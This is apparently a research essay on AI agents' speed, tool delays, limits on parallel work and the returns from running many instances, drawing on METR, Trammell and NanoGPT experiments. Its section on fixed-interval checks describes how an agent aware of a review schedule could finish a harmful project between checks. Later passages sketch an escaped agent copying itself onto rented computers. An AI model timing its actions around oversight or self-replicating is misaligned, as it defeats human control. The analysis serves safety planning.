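*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast coding agents write in ordinary use. It covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers worked with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The median speed, including the delay before the model starts to write, was 46.8 tokens per second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex. If a token is about three-quarters of an English word, Claude's speed is about 35 words per second. About two-fifths of Codex's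 output was reasoning rather than finished work. Codex slowed from about 43 tokens per second with a short context to 29 near its context limit, so long jobs may run somewhat slower than short ones.

Tools took up 59.8% of the time between a developer's request and the agent's answer. Most tool calls were almost instant, but the 4% that lasted longer than a minute accounted for 85% of all tool time. Some of the slow calls started another agent or asked the user a question, so the 59.8% includes other agents' work and time spent waiting for the user.

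Other measurements of how much time agents spend outside the language model vary widely with the task. *SPORK* (2026) reports the share of time spent in tools on three standard tests. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, ran ten agent applications and found that in five of them, tools and other parts outside the model took about as much time as the model or more.

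| Source | Agents' work | Share of time outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| *SPORK* | Using business databases | 16% |
| *SPORK* | General assistant questions | 19% |
| Yuan and colleagues | General assistant questions | up to 28.7% |
| *SPORK* | Hard web research | 37% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Everyday programming | 59.8% |
| Chang and colleagues | Operating a computer desktop | over 70% |
| Chang and colleagues | Automated machine-learning research | 90% |

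The low figures for the tools' share of time come partly from how the tests were set up. *SPORK*'s database test, for example, simulates the tools, with a minimum delay of two seconds. Yuan and colleagues ran two mid-sized open models on their own server, and a slower model lowers the tools' share because it takes up more of the total time. The research agents are the most relevant to dangerous autonomy, since automating AI research is one of the feared outcomes. They spent 90% of their time waiting for experiments.

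Starting an agent also takes time. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that setting up the agent and its isolated workspace took 31–48% of the total time on tasks that averaged 5 to 11 minutes. Splitting a long project into ten-minute jobs, each with a fresh workspace, would mean repeating this setup for every job.

In ordinary use, an agent's longest waits are for people. In Zhu and colleagues' data, waiting for the developer made up 92.3% of the length of an average session. Many developers had left a session open overnight or longer, but even with each pause capped at an hour, the share was 64.3%. An average session contained about 40 minutes of writing and tool use spread over 8.2 hours, or over 1.8 hours with the cap. Without the waits for people, an agent could therefore have done the same work roughly 3 to 12 times faster. This is a reason not to judge an unsupervised agent's speed by how long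 supervised sessions take.

### Converting human hours into clock hours

An instance working at ten times human speed finishes a job in a tenth of the time only if every part of the job speeds up. If some of it is waiting that takes just as long for an agent as for a person, the conversion is

clock time = H × ((1 − w)/s + w)

where H is the time a human expert would need, w is the share of that time spent on waiting that doesn't speed up, and s is how many times faster the agent does everything else. The formula describes one instance doing one sequence of work, and leaves aside the question of which steps several instances could do at once.

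If a fifth of a 16-hour job is waiting and an agent does the rest 20 times faster than a person, the waiting still takes 3.2 hours and the other 12.8 hours of work shrink to 0.64. The whole job takes 3.84 hours. That makes the agent only about four times faster overall, and even an infinitely fast agent would need 3.2 hours.

The table gives the clock time for the same 16-hour job under other assumptions.

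| Share of waiting (w) | s = 10 | s = 20 | s = 100 | No matter how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 hours | 1.6 hours | 1.0 hours | 0.8 hours |
| 20% | 4.5 hours | 3.8 hours | 3.3 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 50% | 8.8 hours | 8.4 hours | 8.1 hours | 8.0 hours |

The difference between 10 and 100 times human speed, the two ends of Amodei's range, therefore matters a lot for jobs with little waiting and very little for jobs that are half waiting.

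It would be a mistake to put the measured tool shares into the formula as w. They are shares of the agent's time, and w is a share of the human's. In the 3.84-hour example, the agent spends 83% of its time waiting, although w is only 20%. If f is the measured share, the agent's overall speed is

s × (1 − f) + f

times that of a person. With s = 20, the 60% that Zhu and colleagues found gives an overall speed of 8.6 and a w of about 7%. The 90% for research agents gives an overall speed of 2.9 and a w of about 31%. These are illustrations, because nobody has measured s directly for these agents, and the calculation assumes that a person would run the same tools for just as long.

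Hardware companies are working mainly on making models write faster. According to Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* (2026), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said at the company's GTC conference that he could see Nvidia running relatively big models at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens per second. That is at least 200 times the median speed of Claude in Zhu and colleagues' data. But the average request in that data took 4.3 minutes, 2.5 of which were spent on tools, so even a model that wrote instantly would have finished only about 1.7 times as fast.

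In the same conversation, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said that human developers rarely worry about how long a C compiler (a program that turns code into something a computer can run) takes to start, but that such delays will slow down agents that work far faster than people. He also expects business software to need redesigning so that agents can read and change spreadsheets and documents through code.

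Engineering can therefore remove some of the waiting. Chang and colleagues found that many search requests from a commercial application repeated earlier ones. Storing the answers removed 35.2% of the redundant search calls and cut the total time spent on searches by 19.3%. Other waiting is harder to remove. A six-hour training experiment takes six hours unless someone finds a smaller experiment that answers the same question or runs the original on more computing power.

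### Amount of work and length of task

A week has 168 hours, so an agent that runs all week at four times human speed overall does 672 hours of human work. At 40 hours a week, that would take a person nearly 17 weeks, or about four months. Working through nights and weekends contributes slightly more to this gain than speed does, since an agent at human speed would still work 4.2 times as many hours in a week as a person.

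The 672 hours measure a total amount of work, so they don't show that the agent could finish a single task of that length. With a 16-hour horizon, the agent could attempt 42 tasks of 16 hours each in one week and complete about 21 of them. On the simple version of METR's curve, its odds of completing a single 672-hour task would be 1 to 42, a chance of about 2%. This is a guess, because METR's tasks are far too short to test performance at that length.

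Speed can compensate for a low success rate by allowing more attempts. If each week-long attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the agent would need about 30 attempts, or seven months, for an even chance of succeeding at least once. But attempts at the same task aren't independent, and more of them wouldn't help with tasks that an agent fails every time, as GPT-5 did with some.

For the same reason, an agent can look better than an expert under a short deadline and worse under a long one. Suppose an agent with a two-hour horizon attempts a set of eight-hour tasks and succeeds on about 20% of them. At an overall speed of four, each attempt takes two hours. For simplicity, assume that the agent always succeeds on the same fifth of the tasks and always fails on the rest. After two hours it has completed a fifth of the tasks and the expert has completed almost none. After eight hours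 the expert has completed about half, and after two or three days nearly all, but the agent is still at a fifth.

As agents' horizons lengthen, people need longer deadlines to overtake them. An agent with a 40-hour horizon, roughly what was reported for the best models in late 2026, would succeed on about 83% of eight-hour tasks and finish each in two hours. A person would need well over a working day to match that success rate. The expert's advantage moves to tasks that take several weeks, where there are few measurements of people or agents.

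### Checks at fixed intervals

Speed also weakens safeguards that depend on people checking an agent's work at set times. A manager who checks on a colleague once a day sees the result of about eight hours' work. An agent running around the clock at four times human speed overall does 96 human hours of work between daily checks, more than two working weeks. To check the agent after every eight human hours of work, the manager would have to look every two hours, day and night. A hundred such agents do 9,600 human hours of work in a day, more than one person does in four years.

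Reading all of the agents' output soon becomes impossible. If reviewing work takes a tenth as long as a person would need to do it, the 96 human hours of work that one agent does in a day take 9.6 hours to review, which is longer than a full-time reviewer's workday.

The risk from an autonomous agent depends on whether it could finish something harmful between two checks, and therefore on both its speed and its horizon. A project that would take a person 40 hours takes an agent at an overall speed of four ten hours. If the agent started at a random time, a daily check would fall within those ten hours about 42% of the time. If it knew the schedule and started just after a check, it would always finish before the next one. To be sure of catching the project by its halfway point, people would have to check at least every five hours. At an overall speed of ten, they would have to check at least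 every two hours, even though the agent's horizon hadn't changed.

Checks could instead be tied to the agent's actions. Requiring approval before every action would be slow, because the median step in Zhu and colleagues' data took about five seconds of writing and a tenth of a second of tool time. Requiring it only for slow or consequential steps would add much less delay. In automated research, where experiments take up 90% of the time, a ten-minute review before a six-hour experiment would lengthen it by less than 3%. An agent working at a hundred times human speed would still have to wait for the review, and the reviewer would see its plan before it used the computing power. This works only if the agent can't start experiments, move money or copy itself without approval.

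## How much of a long project can be done at the same time

A faster instance shortens every step it works on. An extra instance helps only if it has something useful to do while the others work, and in most long projects some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Project planners call the longest chain of such steps the critical path. A project takes at least as long as its critical path, however many workers it has.

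Suppose a project needs 1,000 hours of expert work, and its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order, takes 200 hours. One instance working at human speed would finish in 1,000 hours. Extra instances can take over the other 800 hours of work, but the critical path still takes 200 hours, so the project finishes at most five times faster however many instances join.

Running an instance faster shortens the critical path. At ten times human speed, the critical path takes 20 hours instead of 200. A single instance at that speed would finish all the work in 100 hours, half the time that an unlimited number of human-speed instances would need.

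### Why speed and number aren't interchangeable

If no instance sits idle while a step is ready to start, n instances at human speed finish the example project in at most

200 + 800/n

hours. Whenever an instance does sit idle, every step that could start is already under way, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter. That can't go on for more than 200 hours. The rest of the time, all n instances are busy.

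| Instances | At human speed | At ten times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 hours | 100 hours |
| 5 | 360 hours | 36 hours |
| 20 | 240 hours | 24 hours |
| 100 | 208 hours | 20.8 hours |
| No limit | 200 hours | 20 hours |

The first 20 instances save 760 hours, and all the others together save at most 40 more.

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, writes it as

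maximum speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

where f is the share of the work that speeds up and S is how many times faster that share gets. In the example, f is 80% and S is the number of instances. Duraisamy applies the law to science. If AI does 40% of the work 90 times faster, the whole gets done only about 65% faster, and even an infinitely powerful AI couldn't raise that above 67%. He calls this a simplistic analysis, because it assumes that the bottlenecks keep the same proportions.

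Waiting limits the gain from speed in the same way. If 60 of the 200 hours on the critical path are spent waiting for training runs, an agent that works ten times as fast cuts the path to 74 hours instead of 20.

Speed also doesn't make the chain easier to follow. Extra instances reduce the longest stretch one agent has to manage from 1,000 hours to 200, and only handovers between agents could reduce it further.

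Instances can sometimes work on several steps of a chain at once by guessing the results of earlier steps. If each step has only two possible results, one instance can do the first step while two others do the second, each assuming a different result. Four more can do the third step, and so on. Doing ten steps at once this way takes 1,023 instances, so about a thousand instances could speed up the work as much as making one instance ten times faster. With ten possible results per step, doing just three steps at once takes 111 instances. Guessing doesn't work if nobody can list the possible results beforehand, which is common in debugging and research.

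### The parallelisation exponent

Nobody knows the critical path of a whole field of research, so economists and forecasters use a single number, the parallelisation exponent, to describe how much extra workers add. If the exponent is λ, having N times as many workers has the same effect as making the existing ones N^λ times faster. Extra workers therefore help as much as a proportional increase in speed when λ is 1, and add nothing when λ is 0.

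| Exponent | 50 times as many workers | 1,000 times as many | 1 million times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 15 times the speed | 126 times | 15,800 times |
| 0.4 | 4.8 times | 16 times | 251 times |
| 0.3 | 3.2 times | 7.9 times | 63 times |

At an exponent of 0.4, fifty instances speed up a project about fivefold. If a developer could use the same chips to run either fifty instances at human speed or one at fifty times human speed, the one fast instance would give about ten times the speedup. In practice, running a model faster usually takes extra computing power for the same amount of work.

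The exponent is now a standard part of forecasts. For example, Davidson and Houlden (2025) include diminishing returns to parallel labour as a parameter in their model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* But nobody has a reliable value for AI agents. The 0.4 comes from a discussion under a post by the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, where someone described it as about the harshest penalty they had heard of and traced it to studies of human software engineers.

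### Three imaginary companies

The post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) uses a thought experiment to estimate how much automation would speed up AI research. It compares three companies that each have the computing power of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year.

| Company | Time | Researchers | Quality of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | All like the median at a leading AI company |
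| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | What a leading AI company could get by hiring quickly |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | All like the world's 100 best |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who work 50 times faster than people, so each gets 50 years of working time in a calendar year. The factor of 50 includes a threefold gain from working around the clock and some gain from better coordination.

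Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. They think the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so automation should speed up progress in AI algorithms at least tenfold, and their best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to do much worse than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp to gain little, has to explain why more labour would stop helping at just the level that today's companies have reached. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. The aliens could run the same thought experiment with a human company as AutomatedCorp, and would be wrong to conclude that the human company would gain little.

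Greenblatt and Lifland expect each additional researcher to add less. They assume an exponent of 0.7 for the increase from 800 researchers to 4,000, and 0.3 for the increase from 4,000 to 200,000. Multiplying the number of researchers by 5 in the first case, or by 50 in the second, therefore has about the same effect as making them work three times faster. AutomatedCorp's advantage in labour comes mostly from its fiftyfold speed. With its larger numbers included, its labour is equivalent to about 160 times NormalCorp's. The guess of 20 is much lower, which is reasonable because AutomatedCorp has no more computing power for experiments than NormalCorp.

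One commenter objected that SlowCorp isn't a fair mirror image of AutomatedCorp. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and couldn't finish a normal training run, which takes longer than a week. The commenter argued that it would flounder because today's methods suit today's ratio of researchers to chips, and that AutomatedCorp wouldn't suffer in the same way. A fairer comparison would use a SlowCorp whose methods had developed under its own limits, but the commenter had no intuition about what that company would achieve. Greenblatt and Lifland had asked readers to ignore difficulties with splitting up training runs, but another commenter tried to and couldn't.

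A second objection was about experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland doubted that a shortage of computing power would cancel most of the gain from more labour, because the field's computing power had already grown more than ten-million-fold in 12 years. A commenter answered that progress may depend on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which hadn't grown nearly as much. For example, researchers could hardly have developed tool use on models the size of GPT-2, which weren't smart enough to learn it. The reply was that automated researchers could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. This might mean training with a thousandth of the computation, equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress by the reply's estimate. The commenter thought this strategy was plausible.

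Another commenter thought tenfold was more likely than 20-fold, because the difficulty of managing many research groups and combining their results may grow faster than the number of groups. The reply was that even with an exponent of 0.4, the extra workers would still provide a fivefold gain, much less than the gain from speed.

The estimate is no more reliable than the intuitions behind it, and it assumes agents that match the best human researchers. It also assumes experiments that need very little compute, with 100 chips training a model about as capable as GPT-4 in a week. Chang and colleagues' research agents spent 90% of their time waiting for experiments, so a fiftyfold speed would require a similar cut in the compute that experiments need.

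One commenter suggested replacing the competing intuitions with simple models of research as a tree of steps. If the tree is deep and narrow, extra workers hardly help, and if it is wide, they can work around any slow step. The person who replied doubted that such models would add much to studying how parallel AI research already is.

### Trammell's ceiling on useful researchers

A year later, Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argued in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the usual exponent doesn't capture the limits on parallel work. With a constant exponent, every doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, so enough researchers could reach any pace. Trammell finds this implausible. However many of today's engineers join a robot factory, they won't double its productivity in ten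 minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

He therefore adds a second input. Raw research effort is the supply of researchers, computing power and equipment. "Parallelization technology" is whatever lets people divide research, carry out the parts at the same time, coordinate them and combine the results. His examples are an accurate simulator of the factory's production line, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and Anthropic's agent teams. Whichever input is scarcer limits progress:

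effective research effort = the smaller of raw effort and the effort that current technology can put to use at once

For example, if a company's tools can keep 10,000 instances usefully busy, another 990,000 add nothing until the tools improve.

Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that research was limited more by a shortage of researchers than by how much work could be done at the same time. If so, historical data mostly describe research that hadn't reached the limit on parallel work. They don't show what would happen if automation multiplied the number of researchers within a few years.

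The question matters most for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research and so produce still better AI systems. In the simplest version, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find better algorithms. Ideas also get harder to find, so the loop accelerates only if each improvement brings in enough new research effort to make up for that. In the usual models, economists judge this by whether the quality of algorithms has historically grown faster than the research inputs behind it. If it hasn't, Trammell's model doesn't produce an explosion either. If it has, the outcome depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

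1. If it improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, the explosion happens as in the usual models.
2. If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but more slowly.
3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

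He gives two reasons why AI research has such a ceiling. First, experiments have serial depth, because some computations in every training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each one takes advances such as faster chips. Second, the thinking needs coordination, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they make different plans, learn from each other's results, spread out over promising directions and combine their work.

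Running every possible experiment at once wouldn't avoid the serial depth. A model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people. New instances can start with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the same context, and they can share code, experiment logs and results that other instances can use directly. Replacing human researchers with AI could therefore bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But there would still be a limit, and an AI workforce that keeps growing would eventually reach it. Research on raising that limit would also be limited in how many researchers could work on it at once.

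He also lists gains that don't depend on the number of instances. Individual instances could become more intelligent and better at judging which experiments to run. They presumably wouldn't leave to found competitors. Developers could in time make their thinking more varied than that of human teams, though today it is much less varied.

Models without this ceiling can predict very fast growth. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy with fully automated software research and 5% automation elsewhere. Within six years, the simulation reached a singularity, or growth that accelerates without limit. They found that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if task automation advances fast enough. But Trammell writes that no model used by economists or AI forecasters so far has included parallelization technology.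 If that is true of this model, its six-year estimate assumes that companies can always put more AI researchers to good use.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows why the number of AI researchers still matters. In its growth model, more capable AI raises the limit on what automated research can achieve, but only more efficient AI or more computing power adds researchers. Since ideas get harder to find, a fixed number of automated researchers can't keep progress growing exponentially. An intelligence explosion therefore requires a growing workforce in this model, and Trammell's model implies that even this may not be enough.

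Trammell says that how fast parallelization technology improves is an important empirical question that researchers have barely studied. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently. The results would show at what group size extra agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. In the full paper, he also proposes studying the history of NanoGPT improvements. Improvements that work independently of each other could have been found at the same time, while those that build on each other probably had to come in order.

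### Bounds for three simple tasks

*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) proves exact limits for much simpler work. It studies idealised agents built on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Each of w agents receives an equal part of the input, and the agents send each other short messages. The table gives the time and number of messages they need, ignoring constant factors.

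| Task | Time with w agents | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one item in a long list | Fixed | Fixed |
| Tracking a state through N changes | N/w + log w | w |
| Answering a question with k dependent lookups | k | k |

Finding an item, as in the search through stolen email, is the easy case. Each agent searches its own part, and the one that finds the item reports it.

Several agents can sometimes split the work of tracking a state, even though each change acts on the result of the one before. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' simplest example is deciding whether a long row of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. One agent needs a number of steps proportional to the length of the row. Several agents can each report whether their own stretch has an odd number of ones, then combine the reports in pairs. With a million digits and a thousand agents, the time falls from about a million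 steps to about a thousand, plus about ten rounds of combining. This works because each agent can summarise its stretch without knowing what came before. The proof covers cases where the possible summaries form a fixed, finite set. In a real project, an agent working on a later stage would need a summary for every state the earlier stages might leave the work in.

When each lookup depends on the result of the one before, dividing the lookups among agents saves no time in the worst case. To find the boss of George's friend, the agents first have to find out who the friend is. If the facts are spread over different agents, a question with ten such steps takes about ten rounds, whether there are two agents or 2,000. Extra agents let the group hold more facts, but they also increase the total work.

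Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also proved that, in their model, a group can't save time unless the agents communicate more as the task grows. Agents that work independently and then vote can match a cooperating group's speed on the odd-or-even problem, but if each voter reads the whole row, the number of voters needed grows exponentially with the number of digits. The cooperating group needs only one agent per digit. A single agent can always imitate the group by doing each agent's work in turn, with about the same total computation. In this model, then, one fast agent can replace many slow ones, but the reverse isn't always true.

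They tested these results with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using cooperation rules they wrote themselves. On documents of up to 100,000 words, agents that split up the text found a hidden fact almost every time, while voting became less reliable as the documents grew. On chains of lookups, the time grew with the number of steps, as the theory predicts. The tasks are artificial and have exact answers, so the experiments provide little evidence about how well agents divide a messy project. They do support the proofs' main distinction, between work that only involves a lot of material and work where each question depends on the previous answer.

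### Wide and deep projects

The most that extra instances could speed up a project is its total work divided by its critical path. The hours in this table are invented to show how widely this limit can vary.

| Project | Total work | Critical path | Largest gain from number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking 100,000 servers for a known weakness | 200,000 hours | 2 hours | 100,000 times |
| The 1,000-hour example | 1,000 hours | 200 hours | 5 times |
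| Debugging one system, where each fix uncovers the next fault | 50 hours | 40 hours | 1.25 times |

Scanning servers is wide work, and failures on some servers don't affect the rest. Debugging is deep work, which a faster agent finishes sooner, but adding a second agent hardly speeds it up.

Most projects that would amount to dangerous autonomy contain both wide work, which many agents can do at once, and deep work, which has to be done in sequence. An attacker's search for a way into a company's network is wide, but moving through that network is deep, because each move depends on what the last one revealed. Automated AI research is wide within each round of experiments and deep from one round to the next. Ten rounds of six-hour experiments take at least 60 hours, whether each round has ten experiments or 10,000. An escaped agent could copy itself onto rented computers quickly, since each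 copy can help make more, and ten doublings turn one copy into about a thousand. Keeping the copies running is much deeper work, and its pace depends partly on how defenders respond.

Working on many targets at the same time can also shorten the chain of steps that must be done in order. Suppose breaking into a typical server takes a 40-hour chain of dependent steps, but one server in 10,000 has a mistake that reduces the chain to two hours. A group of agents that scans 100,000 servers should find about ten of these and can skip the 40-hour version. An attacker who needs one particular server can't choose an easier one.

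## Whether more instances bring new ideas or repeat the same ones

Instances that scan different servers can't repeat each other's work, because each has its own list. But a thousand instances looking for a good idea have no list to divide up, so they may all come up with the same one. In July 2026, METR described this as a puzzle. If an agent can improve an algorithm more than a person can for $1,000, why not run it twice and get twice the gain?

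According to METR, an agent may be able to find only some of the possible improvements. The first run finds most of those and leaves little for a second. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) worked out this idea three months earlier in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty compare the possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple, while an agent is a robot that picks cheaply and quickly but can reach only the lower branches. A low apple is one that the agent can reach, so an improvement that people find easy could still be high up for an agent.

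Each dollar finds a fixed proportion of the apples still within reach, so every further dollar finds fewer than the last. If the agent can reach a share q of the apples, the share left on the tree is

q · e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − q) · e^(−hH)

where H and A are the spending on people and agents, and h and a are the rates at which each finds apples. The first part of the formula covers the low apples, which both can pick. The second covers the high ones, where spending on agents makes no difference.

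Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the apples and finds them at a rate of 1 per $1,000, compared with 0.1 for a person. Working alone, each would pick the following share of all the apples on the tree.

| Spending | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 35% | 18% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |

The first $1,000 spent on the agent adds 25 percentage points to the share of apples found, and the second adds 9. The second gain is the same whether the money keeps the first instance running or pays for another that works separately, as long as someone merges the results. Two separate $1,000 runs would each find 63% of the apples within reach, so 63% of what the second found would repeat the first. In this example, the best plan is to spend about $1,800 on agents and any further money on people.

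METR draws three predictions from the model:

1. Agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones.
2. An agent's performance relative to a person's doesn't depend on how much human work has already gone into the problem, because people thin out the high and low branches equally.
3. It does depend on how much agent work has gone in, because agents thin out only the low branches.

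Under the third prediction, one agent can be worth a week of a person's time, but two agents may not be worth two weeks. Cunningham and Shetty give loose estimates of what agents could add to well-optimised algorithms in March 2026, putting it at about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another.

A better model can solve harder problems, which more copies of the old one can't do. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao on a list of open problems collected from the work of Paul Erdős. AI had helped solve about fifty, leaving some six hundred, and Tao thought a few more might be solved with the next big advance in models.

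Unlike Trammell's ceiling, which limits how many researchers can work at the same time, the apple-picking limit would hold even if the instances worked one after another. But Cunningham and Shetty leave out the possibility that one discovery makes others easier, and they admit that human discoveries do open up room for agents to discover more.

### Two experiments on NanoGPT

METR measures an agent's ability by its expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person would make equal progress on a problem. In the example, this is about $5,100, where the two columns of the table cross.

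METR estimated expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate how much human work the progress took, METR interviewed two leading contributors. They said six of their records, which together cut the time by 9.8%, had taken 142 hours. A language model's estimates of the effort behind each record gave a roughly similar rate. METR settled on 16 hours for each 1% gain, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

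METR then gave six models one long run each, starting from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 chips for experiments and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times.

The apparent improvements by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. Their final programs were no faster than the one they started with, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the largest gain, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have bought a 4% gain.

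GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, mostly new combinations of the same few settings. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the two best models' ideas were good enough to accept, but described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs".

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
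|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks it probably underestimated the human hours, which would make the true horizons longer. Its setup wasted money, since experiments made up 70–90% of most runs' cost, but METR doubts a cheaper setup would change the horizons much. An earlier agent had already contributed to the starting program, which should shorten the horizons. The method measures only agents working alone, not how much they help people, and it suits problems where progress comes in small, regular steps.

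The experiment doesn't quite test the puzzle, because METR didn't start a second run from the end of the first. The newer models gained roughly the same amount from each doubling of their spending, up to thousands of dollars, so their returns fell steeply but didn't hit the hard ceiling of the apple-picking model.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger search on a related contest. The goal is to train the model in as few steps as possible, mainly by changing the optimiser, which adjusts the model's weights during training. In two weeks, agents based on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did about 10,000 training runs and beat the 2,990-step human baseline by 60 steps. They were very good at tuning and combining known methods. But in a round that accepted only ideas that passed a novelty check, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

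The agents also needed new human records to keep improving. Opus 4.7 found one of the methods in its best result only because a restart led it to look at recent human contributions. In effect, people were adding new ideas that the agents could easily find, which the apple-picking model doesn't account for.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares newer models on the same contest by the share they closed of the gap between a starting point of 3,290 steps and the human record of 2,600. Within 24 hours, Claude Fable 5 closed 41% of the gap, Opus 4.8 closed 16% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. Fable 5's best run lasted 8.7 days and closed 82%. Half of that gain came on the first day and the other half over the remaining 7.7 days, so returns fell steeply but the run kept improving. None of the models matched the human record.

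Most human ideas aren't deep either. When METR classified the first 77 records on the original contest, it rated the four that credited AI agents as shallow or moderate. It found them little different from recent human records, and four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas. One agent discovered that the training program had been ignoring a setting, a problem people had missed for months.

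### Trying again

The number of attempts also matters on tasks that an agent either completes or doesn't. If an agent has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts is

1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 90%

By this arithmetic, an agent with a short horizon could complete long tasks just by trying often enough.

But extra attempts don't help on tasks that an agent always fails. GPT-5 always failed about a third of METR's roughly two-hour tasks and always succeeded on another third. If it succeeds half the time on the rest, its overall success rate on a first attempt is 50%. The table compares the success rates extra attempts would then achieve with those they would achieve if the agent had a 50% chance on every task.

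| Attempts per task | Every task is a coin toss | GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 5 | 97% | 66% |
| 22 | almost 100% | 67% |

With GPT-5's pattern, the last 17 attempts add about one percentage point.

The ceiling may be somewhat higher than two-thirds, because "always failed" is based on only a few attempts. An agent with a 10% chance of success on a task would fail all six of METR's runs about 53% of the time, so it might solve some of the "always failed" tasks if given 22 attempts.

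Retrying also requires a way to recognise success. An agent can test a stolen password by trying it, but if it writes 22 research plans, it still has to pick one. Even a good check becomes less useful as tasks get harder. Suppose a check accepts all correct work and 5% of failures. If 10% of attempts succeed, about 69% of the accepted results are correct. If only 1% succeed, the share falls to about 17%, and further attempts produce more false successes along with the real ones.

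### Making instances less alike

The apple-picking model gives every instance the same reach, but developers could make instances differ by giving them different prompts or fine-tuning groups of them for particular jobs, as Amodei suggests. The thousandth copy is also as able as the first, whereas a company that hires a thousand people usually has to accept weaker candidates.

The strongest evidence that different prompts help comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. Nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 researched how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. They worked separately but shared findings and code. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than the weak one, and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers.

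In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), each instance in one team got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as giving some training examples more weight than others. That team scored 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Two researchers who had spent seven days tuning existing methods scored 0.23. A team without assigned directions made much less progress but still scored almost three times as high as the researchers.

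Wen and colleagues also measured how much the instances repeated each other. They had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, then calculated the Shannon entropy of the mix. For nine instances, the entropy is zero if all use the same family and about 3.2 bits if each uses a different one. The team without directions quickly settled on a few families, while the team with directions kept exploring more widely.

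This doesn't show that copies produce similar ideas when they work alone, because the instances could read each other's findings and some may have copied whatever was ahead at the time. The comparison also involved only one team of each kind. When Anthropic tried one of the team's best methods on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement.

A later experiment found no benefit from variety. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to train ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, out of small models. The variety of the agents' ideas stayed flat or fell slightly while their scores kept rising. Giving the agents different starting ideas from experienced researchers didn't help.

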